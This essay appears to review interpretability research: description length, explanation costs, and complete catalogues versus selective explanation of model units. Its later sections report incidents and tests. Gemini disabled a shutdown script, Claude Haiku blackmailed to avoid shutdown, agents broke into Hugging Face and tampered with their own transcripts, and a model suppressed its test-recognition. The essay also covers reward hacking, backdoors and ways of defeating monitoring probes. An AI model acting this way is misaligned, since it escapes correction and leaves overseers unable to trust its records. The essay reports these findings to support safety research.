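A researcher with enough space can describe almost anything a unit does, if only by listing every text that activates it, but it is hard to make the description both short and accurate. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure this trade-off with description length, the number of bits (answers to yes-or-no questions) needed to send an explanation to someone else. For any error ε that the receiver will accept, they look for the shortest explanation that keeps the error below ε. By this standard, a unit has no short description if every explanation accurate enough to be useful is long.

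They use GPT-2 as an example. To send the activation at one token, the sender names each active SAE feature and gives its strength. If L features are active out of a dictionary of D, and each strength takes B bits, then

description length ≈ L × (B + log₂ D)

Identifying the 65 active features out of 25,000 and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. The dictionary cuts the length by about three-quarters but loses 7 percent of the variance.

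Using fewer active features does not always shorten the description. In the extreme case, a dictionary has a separate entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. Their formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405, and a dictionary with one entry per passage would explain nothing. They found a similar pattern in SAEs for images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest descriptions had features that look like pen strokes. Those with more active features broke the digits into small fragments, and those with fewer had memorized whole digits.

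Some units may have no short description because their activations follow no pattern. Suppose a unit activates on 20 tokens with nothing in common, out of the 50,257 in GPT-2's vocabulary. There are about 2²⁵¹ sets of 20 tokens, so an exact description of most of them takes about 251 bits, no matter who or what writes it. In practice, that means listing the tokens. Naming only ten of them would halve the length of the explanation but leave out the other ten.

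A description of the days of the week is much shorter because the reader already knows which seven words it covers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore defines the length of an explanation relative to background knowledge. The same unit can have a much shorter description for a chemist than for other readers.

### Clear effects with unclear causes

Some features can be described briefly only by their effects, like the one that makes Gemma write words connected with reputation. Paulo and colleagues call these output features. The reputation feature activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation, but a person can only use that description to predict where it activates by guessing the next word, which is what the model was trained to do.

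For such features, giving the explainer a different kind of evidence helps more than using a more capable explainer. If researchers strengthen the feature and show the explainer the resulting output, it only has to identify a simple pattern. But strengthening a feature too much can make the model produce much the same words whatever the prompt, which makes almost any feature look easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed intervention strength, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions.

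### Counting on a curve

Other structures are hard to describe because each unit represents only part of them. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it has to compute the length of the current line, compare that with the usual width and determine whether the next word will fit.

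Ten features track the number of characters in the line so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider later in the line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation. Attention heads rotate this curve so that it matches a similar curve for the line width when the line is nearly full. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed where the model broke the line.

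Each of the ten features has an accurate short label, such as "35 to 55 characters into the line". But someone with only the labels would not know that the features form a curve, or that the model compares counts by rotating it. Gurnee and colleagues call the difficulty of understanding a model in such fragments a "complexity tax". Their account of the curve is much simpler than a list of features and their interactions, and it led them to predict correctly that inserting "@@" into ordinary text would disrupt the model's prediction of a line break. "@@" is a marker in records of code changes, and some of the heads that measure line length also respond to it.

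People can put this structure into words, with some help from mathematics, but reading examples was not enough to find it. The researchers saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks and could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. They saw the differences only when they tested the features on artificial text with known line lengths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automated labels for SAE features in open models also often miss the features' role in counting.

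A more capable explainer could probably help here, especially one that designs its own tests, and Gurnee and colleagues expect agents to speed up this kind of work. But counting characters is an easy case, because the researchers could vary the number and watch the activations change. They warn that the approach becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to vary along a scale.

### What a text bottleneck leaves out

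Natural language autoencoders measure more directly how much of an activation fits into words, because they reconstruct it using only a text of under 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance this way. Words may also be able to express the other 20 to 40 percent, since the share recovered was still rising with training and some of the error may come from the reconstructor, which may not make full use of a good description.

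The length limit probably matters too. When the researchers shortened the explanations to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became much worse. Fluent English carries perhaps 4 bits per token, judging by how well language models predict it, so 500 tokens hold about 2,000 bits. The dictionary for GPT-2, a far smaller model than Claude, needed 1,405 bits to capture 93 percent of the variance. An activation from Claude may therefore need more than 500 tokens to describe.

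Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why an explanation might omit a particular fact, none of which implies that the fact is impossible to express: it was never in the activation, describing it does little to improve the reconstruction, or the verbalizer has not yet learned to report it. Their tests include a possible example of each. Explanations hardly improved at revealing a blogger's age after the first 100 rounds of training, whatever the researchers changed, so the activations may contain little about it. Clues to a book's period became rarer with long training, which is consistent with training not rewarding their inclusion. Explanations revealed secret words increasingly often for most of the training, so more training might help.

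The 60 to 80 percent is better understood as a lower bound on how much texts of this length can convey to a copy of the model. A person may get less from the same text.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a hidden trigger for harmful behavior might account for only a tiny share of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could not put such a trigger into words, even though other interpretability methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and say it has not hindered their audits so far. If a model cannot put some information into words, a larger verbalizer built from the same model might also fail to.

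### English or a formal language?

Even when a short description exists, English may not express it precisely. Huang and colleagues quote GPT-4's explanation of one neuron, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. More than 30 percent of the explanations for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. This vagueness adds to the errors they counted in the best explanations.

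People usually deal with vagueness by asking the speaker what they meant, but readers of the 2023 explanations had nobody to ask. Huang and colleagues considered having explainers write in a restricted, more exact kind of English, but readers would need training to understand it. If readers need training anyway, the researchers argue, it may be better to use a language with exact rules, such as a programming language. One objection is that explanations are for people, who have to be able to read them. Huang and colleagues grant that English is intuitive and expressive, and that it doesn't require people to learn a special notation.

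Neuron2Graph, the program that Gao and colleagues used to measure precision with little compute, starts with a text that activates the unit and removes earlier words for as long as the unit stays active. It then replaces the remaining words one at a time to see which matter. It produces a list of word patterns, with gaps where any word will do. For the neuron that activates on "don't stop" and "can't stop", two patterns are enough, and they correctly exclude "the bus stop is closed".

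The list gets long when the rule is more general. If a unit responds to any of ten negative words followed by any of five forms of "stop", an exact list has 50 patterns, while an English explanation can be just "a negative word followed by a form of 'stop'". For the feature that responds to food and leftovers, no list would be complete. Adding a condition such as "the text is about food" to the formal language would make it vague again, because a person or a model would have to judge what counts as being about food.

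Formal patterns are therefore better for units that respond to particular words or spellings, and English for those that respond to topics. Researchers can also keep both, using the patterns to make predictions and the English sentence to give people a quick idea of what the unit responds to. A more capable explainer can also make English explanations less vague. For example, an agent that can run the subject model can test whether "specifically periods" excludes question marks by giving the model text that contains one.

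### Can people use the explanations?

A direct way to test an explanation is to see whether people who read it can predict what the unit will do. Oikarinen and colleagues' crowdsourced study of image models comes close to this by having workers mark the images that fit each explanation. An early version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), covered five ways of writing explanations and 100 neurons in each of two models. It used 90 images per explanation and two workers per image, at a total cost of $720. The 2026 version used 180 images per explanation and three workers per image.

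In the later version, the best method's explanations had an average correlation of about 0.11 with the neurons' activations when the researchers used only the workers' marks, and 0.21 when they combined the marks with predictions from a model that matches images to text. Even at 0.21, whether an image fits the explanation accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in activation.

This is partly because the workers often mislabel images and a yes-or-no mark cannot show how strongly a neuron should respond. But each explanation in the test also named only one concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tried longer explanations too, with a model in place of the workers. For one of the image models, explanations that combined 15 concepts scored 0.15, while another method scored 0.23 with three concepts and the best scored 0.38 with fewer than five on average. Extra length helps little if the explainer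 picks the wrong concepts, so better explainers could still improve these explanations without making them longer.

Examples may convey things that a short label leaves out. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, people who saw example images instead of a verbal explanation answered correctly about 80 percent of the time, although their task was easier.

### Concepts that people lack

An explanation can be short and precise in the model's terms and still mean nothing to people if it depends on a concept that nobody has. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because machines have played it better than people for decades. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have and to teach them to grandmasters.

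They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations and searched for directions behind whole sequences of moves. They then applied two filters. The first kept concepts whose information appears in the activations for AlphaZero's games but not in those for human games. The second kept concepts that another AI system, with no prior knowledge of them, could learn and use.

Four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title, tried to solve positions based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, they found its moves more often. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side.

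The result shows that people can learn a concept they lack, and the grandmasters did so without a verbal definition. Schut and colleagues thought that communicating such concepts might require new language, so they relied instead on the players' ability to generalize from examples.

The study had only four players and compared their results before and after training, so practice may account for some of the improvement. It also does not show how many of AlphaZero's ideas are beyond people, because the second filter had removed concepts that were hard to teach to another machine. Many of the concepts in the study combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and a long enough description in existing terms might have covered them. The players were also among the best in the world, and someone who has just learned the rules would probably get little from the same examples.

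A more capable explainer could greatly reduce this problem by teaching people, choosing examples and correcting misunderstandings. The teaching is easy to check in chess, where a player either finds the move or doesn't, but harder to check for a language model's concept of, say, a trustworthy source, because there is no set of correct answers to compare a learner's answers with.

### New words for machine concepts

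Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines do not share. They compare this to chess players developing terms such as "fork" and "pin", without which discussions of the game would be very long. A useful new word is general enough to come up often but specific enough to be informative.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any concept by combining existing words, but argue that new words are still useful because long descriptions are awkward to use and hard to combine. By contrast, someone who has the word "house" can easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse". New words also save space when a concept comes up often. If a concept takes 40 words to explain and comes up 100 times, repeating the explanation takes 4,000 words, while defining a new word once and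 using it 100 times takes 140.

Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea on a language model, adding new words to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent those words. One word was trained to control the length of the model's answers, and another to make them vary. Both convey human concepts to the model. Interpretability needs to convey the model's concepts to people, and only a third word, which stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, goes in that direction. Even then, people have a name for the concept but still have to learn what it means. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect new words to work best for ideas just beyond what people already understand.

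New words might also stop researchers from seeing human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI called a neuron the "sentiment neuron" because its activations tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a label such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from the human concept.

The same caution applies to explanations that mention beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that asked for an odd number but showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they edited the autoencoder's explanation to say that even numbers were penalized, and used the edit to alter the model's activations, Claude chose odd numbers more often. They interpret this as a change in what the model believed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify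 Without Explaining* objects that the altered state might instead be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. It makes the same objection to the claim that Claude recognized tests.

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once models do things that people cannot, though some people expect it to close as models improve. If the gap widens, better explainers would have more to explain, and some of it might be too far from what people know for any explainer to get across.

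### Too much to read

Even if every feature had a short, accurate label in familiar words, the labels would take a long time to read. At ten words per label, understanding what GPT-2 represents at one token would mean reading 65 labels, or 650 words. A 500-token passage would have 325,000 words of labels, which would take about 23 hours to read at 240 words per minute. Spending ten seconds on each label in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 would take about 22 working years, and that dictionary covers only one layer. Natural language autoencoders have the same problem. At 500 tokens of explanation per token, the explanations for a 10,000-token transcript would take about 260 hours to read.

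Reading every label would still not be enough if the features affect each other. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs, and far more groups of three or more. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore argue that features are interpretable only if people can understand each one separately and then add up the explanations, as they do with the meanings of "big", "blue" and "ball" in "big blue ball". If features combine in other ways, the combinations need explanations too.

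Some of an SAE's features are unnecessary. Training an SAE to use few active features encourages it to create a third feature for cases where two others occur together. Suppose that each of the two is active on 10 percent of tokens, independently of the other. Recording which features are active then takes about 0.94 bits per token with two features and 0.95 with three, so the third feature makes the description slightly longer. If the two nearly always occur together, the third feature shortens it. Choosing SAEs that give shorter descriptions would avoid some of the unnecessary features. Arranging features in a hierarchy would also help, since "bird" needs checking only when "animal" is active.

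The greatest savings come from explanations that cover many observations at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this with what they call co-explanation:

co-explanation = log P(all observations | explanation) − sum of log P(each observation | explanation)

It is above zero when an explanation accounts for the observations better together than one by one. The counting curve is an example, because it explains why ten features activate in the order they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current interpretability methods often neglect this quality. Hewitt and colleagues similarly doubt that a complete list of a model's parts would be enough, and mention the small worm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system scientists have fully mapped but still do not understand.

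A stronger explainer might find more of these unifying patterns, but it cannot make people read faster. It can also search explanations and summarize them for people, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest. Each summary then trades some accuracy for brevity, and people who read only the summary rely on a model to choose what to leave out.

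## If not everything can be explained, what should be?

Nobody could read an explanation of every part of a large model, so researchers have to decide which explanations are worth having. Some want a complete catalogue anyway, because a dangerous mechanism might be in a part they leave out. Others would explain a part only when doing so helps answer a particular question, such as why a model deleted a file. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly adopted the second approach in December 2025, and Anthropic's team had moved much closer to it by December 2026.

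### The case for a complete catalogue

Elhage and colleagues argued for completeness before automated interpretability existed, in a passage of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that testingthewaters quotes. Developers and users keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in models years after training. If researchers could turn a network into something like readable source code, they might find such problems before anyone ran into them, and perhaps anticipate problems in later models. Explaining parts on demand can't do this, because someone first has to know what to ask.

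A model's behavior may not show what needs explaining either. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which covers any objectionable computation that could plausibly influence the output. The definition adds that "Misaligned computation need not be observable." A model that schemes while producing a single token counts as misaligned even if the token looks harmless, so an auditor who waits for suspicious output would have no reason to investigate it.

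If a model has one dangerous unit, which could equally be any of its units, and researchers explain 90 percent of the units, they have a 10 percent chance of missing it. If there are five such units, the chance of catching all of them is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The real odds are probably worse, because units that rarely activate are among the hardest to explain, and a unit that responds to a hidden trigger would rarely activate.

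It is also hard to make a catalogue complete enough to show that a model is safe. If the 2 to 4 percent of neuron poles that Cammarata does not yet understand in Qwen3-32B were typical, the earlier example model, with 6.55 million neurons and two poles each, would have 260,000 to 520,000 unexplained poles. A catalogue with that many gaps would not be complete enough, but researchers could use it to decide where to look next.

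### Why Google DeepMind changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of very capable AI and tries the simplest methods first. It measures progress using proxy tasks, tests with a clear result that stand in for the real goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

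The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives the figures. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, but its output voiced suspicion of a test in more than 80 percent of them. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on phrases such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and used the differences as directions for steering the model away from thinking about tests. Its output then voiced less suspicion, and with some of these directions it misbehaved up to 8 or 9 percent of the time. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

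This didn't require a catalogue of units, and Nanda and colleagues report that SAEs did no better than the simple subtraction. It also didn't establish why the model had behaved so well. Anthropic thinks recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the steered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so about 11 percent of the time.

The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. For the first six months it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, and it learned little about whether they were useful. Then it tried them on practical tasks. The researchers had predicted that a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) would work better on unfamiliar text if it used a few SAE features, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model.

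Reconstruction was also less impressive than it looked. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers tended to report the rise in loss on a linear scale, which obscured this. Loss becomes harder to reduce as it falls, so a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

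SAEs did have one clear use, which was suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of. Nanda said they were good at this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and steering did better. This supports keeping a dictionary for open-ended investigations, but only weakly supports explaining every feature in it.

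Some questions can be answered without access to the model's internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

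Nanda and colleagues do not call for ambitious work to stop, and they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time. One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that a ten-year deadline would have excluded such work. The team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected research, but thinks that too many researchers already prefer it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers were following the pragmatic approach.

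*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, raises a different objection, about how the field chooses which methods to keep. It argues that interpretability methods take more resources than methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, yet have to beat them on the same tests. As a result, the field keeps the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The Sonnet case gives this some support, because steering changed the test result but people could still disagree about what the result meant.

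### What Anthropic decided in 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by dividing the model into interpretable components and working out how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with basic research on how models think and generalize.

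This is urgent partly because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The method that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem depends on the model writing down what it is doing. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, researchers will have to find it in the activations.

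The other reason is that models have caused incidents, and someone has to find out why. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found that they had managed to do so in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. These changes were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. It also could not run the main model involved.

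Written reasoning was still useful in that case. OpenAI said its existing monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running. The case for reading activations is therefore that they provide a second source of evidence. If one monitor misses 20 percent of incidents and another misses 50 percent, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 10 percent, but the second monitor adds nothing if it misses every incident that the first one misses.

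For this second source, Anthropic increasingly relies on tools that turn activations into text, such as the autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Lindsey reports that this translation is proving tractable and that the tools are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This caution fits the earlier evidence that autoencoders helped in the auditing game but also invented details.

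Companies can also build a monitor that checks for one thing. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task. Goodfire is also where Cammarata argues for studying every neuron, so the two approaches can coexist in one company.

### Neurons as detectors

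A probe needs labeled examples of what it should detect, which may not exist for a new kind of harm. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could detect harmful text without labeled examples. For each kind of harmful text, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that most activate each neuron, its automated description and a readout of what it adds to the model's output. The chosen neurons' activations then served as the detector.

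These detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The result supports selective use, because a few well-chosen neurons were useful in practice while the rest of the model stayed unexplained. It is weaker evidence for written descriptions, which were only one of three kinds of information used to choose the neurons.

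Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which narrows the search to the neurons that changed. This helped an auditor find behavior that the fine-tuning had hidden, including backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only after a trigger. It also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model unlearn hazardous facts about cybersecurity seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

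This kind of selection still depends on broad coverage, because researchers can only search descriptions that already exist. In the case of Llama 3.1 8B, Choi and colleagues had already described every neuron. Researchers can use cheap descriptions of every unit as an index and save expensive tests for the units they find with it.

### How much does selection save?

The simplest way to select is to explain only the units that are active in one transcript. If a dictionary has N features, k of them are active at each token and the transcript has T tokens, then at most T × k features can be active anywhere in it. The number of features to explain therefore falls by a factor of at least

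N / (T × k)

whenever T × k is smaller than N.

Suppose that 100 features per layer are active at each token in the earlier 320-billion-parameter model, which has 16 million features in each of 100 layers. A transcript of 10,000 tokens then activates at most a million features per layer, a sixteenth of the total. Testing only those features' explanations by detection with Llama 70B would cost at most about $590,000, instead of $9.4 million for all of them. If each feature that appears is active at ten tokens on average, the cost falls to about $59,000.

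The saving on the whole job is much smaller, because nobody can tell which features are active until the dictionaries have been trained, and training them would cost nearly $5 million. With that included, selection reduces the total cost from about $14 million to between $5 million and $6 million.

Neurons need no dictionary, but many more of them are active at once. In the largest Gemma 3 model, the share needed at each token was 21.5 percent by inneratom-ai's count. If every token needed the same neurons, explaining only those would save a factor of 4.7. If each token needed an independent random set, the share needed for a transcript would be

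1 − (1 − 0.215)^T

which is 91 percent after ten tokens and 99 percent after twenty. Real text lies somewhere between these extremes.

A stricter definition of "active" does little to reduce the number of neurons that need explaining in a long transcript. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. On ordinary text, a neuron would reach one of those extremes at about 600 of 10,000 tokens, so nearly every neuron would still count as active. Asking a narrower question reduces the number far more. For example, roughly 200 neurons account for subject-verb agreement in a Llama model.

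An activation-reading explainer doesn't need a list of units. For the example model, training the explainer would cost roughly $20,000 or more. After that, at the earlier prices, describing one layer's activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would cost about $33. This low cost per transcript helps explain why companies that need to investigate particular incidents find such tools attractive despite their errors.

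### What selection can miss

Researchers may select the wrong unit because its description is misleading. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares two features that both seem to represent the color green. The model answered "Green" when asked for the color of grass. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature concerned the numerical codes for colors, and suppressing it changed the answer only when the question asked for green's code.

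The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most. Adding the later features that each one influences improved the score to 0.381, and then adding the words each one promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score suggests that selecting features by what activates them is unreliable, even with a complete catalogue of such descriptions.

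The mistake can matter for safety. In a test scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one of them made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. Similarly, someone searching neuron descriptions for "John" would not find the neuron that Shone and Dunlap saw adding that name.

Explaining only the active units can miss the cause of a bad action, because the cause may be that something stayed inactive. For example, if a model normally refuses dangerous requests because a certain feature activates, that feature may not be active anywhere in a transcript where the model fails to refuse. Comparing the transcript with a similar one in which the model did refuse would reveal the difference, but the auditor has to think of making the comparison.

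Monitors for chosen concepts can also fail when conditions change. Henry cites a 2021 study of a neuron in BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept until the researchers tried a different dataset. He also cites Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer could cause this failure by accident if it trained a model against its own monitor.

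The most serious weakness of explaining only selected units is that it gives limited assurance about future behavior. Explaining the units active in a transcript may show why a model did something in the past, but it will miss a backdoor that no transcript has triggered. Defenders of complete coverage are right that the unexplained part matters for predicting what a model will do, however little it contributes to ordinary behavior.

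### Can complete coverage be made affordable?

Cammarata answers the cost objection by proposing to study the network directly and have AI agents run the experiments. Studying neurons avoids the cost of training dictionaries, but agents cost far more than single-call explanations. At about $0.41 per unit, the earlier estimate for frontier prices, having agents investigate all 6.55 million of the network's neurons would cost $2.7 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of training the network. Investigating each neuron's two poles separately would double that. A large developer could afford this, and would pay only once for a catalogue it could use in every later investigation.

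It is less certain that spending the money would lead to understanding. Henry notes that Goodfire's figures come from preliminary audits and that Goodfire has not begun full audits of models with trillions of parameters. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what goes on inside the leading models. Hilton and Cammarata may be measuring different things, since a researcher can know the main function of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

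Explaining only selected units can also reduce the full catalogue's advantage of being paid for only once. Researchers who save each explanation don't have to pay for it again, so their total cost approaches that of the full catalogue only if their investigations eventually involve nearly every unit. However, they learn nothing about the units they haven't investigated.

Even a catalogue of every unit covers only the situations in which someone tested them. *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies. In 3.9 percent of cases the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. No person has checked the labels, and according to the project, a neuron may act differently on other prompts. Testing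 every neuron on this one question took 1.9 million replies, and a second question would take about as many.
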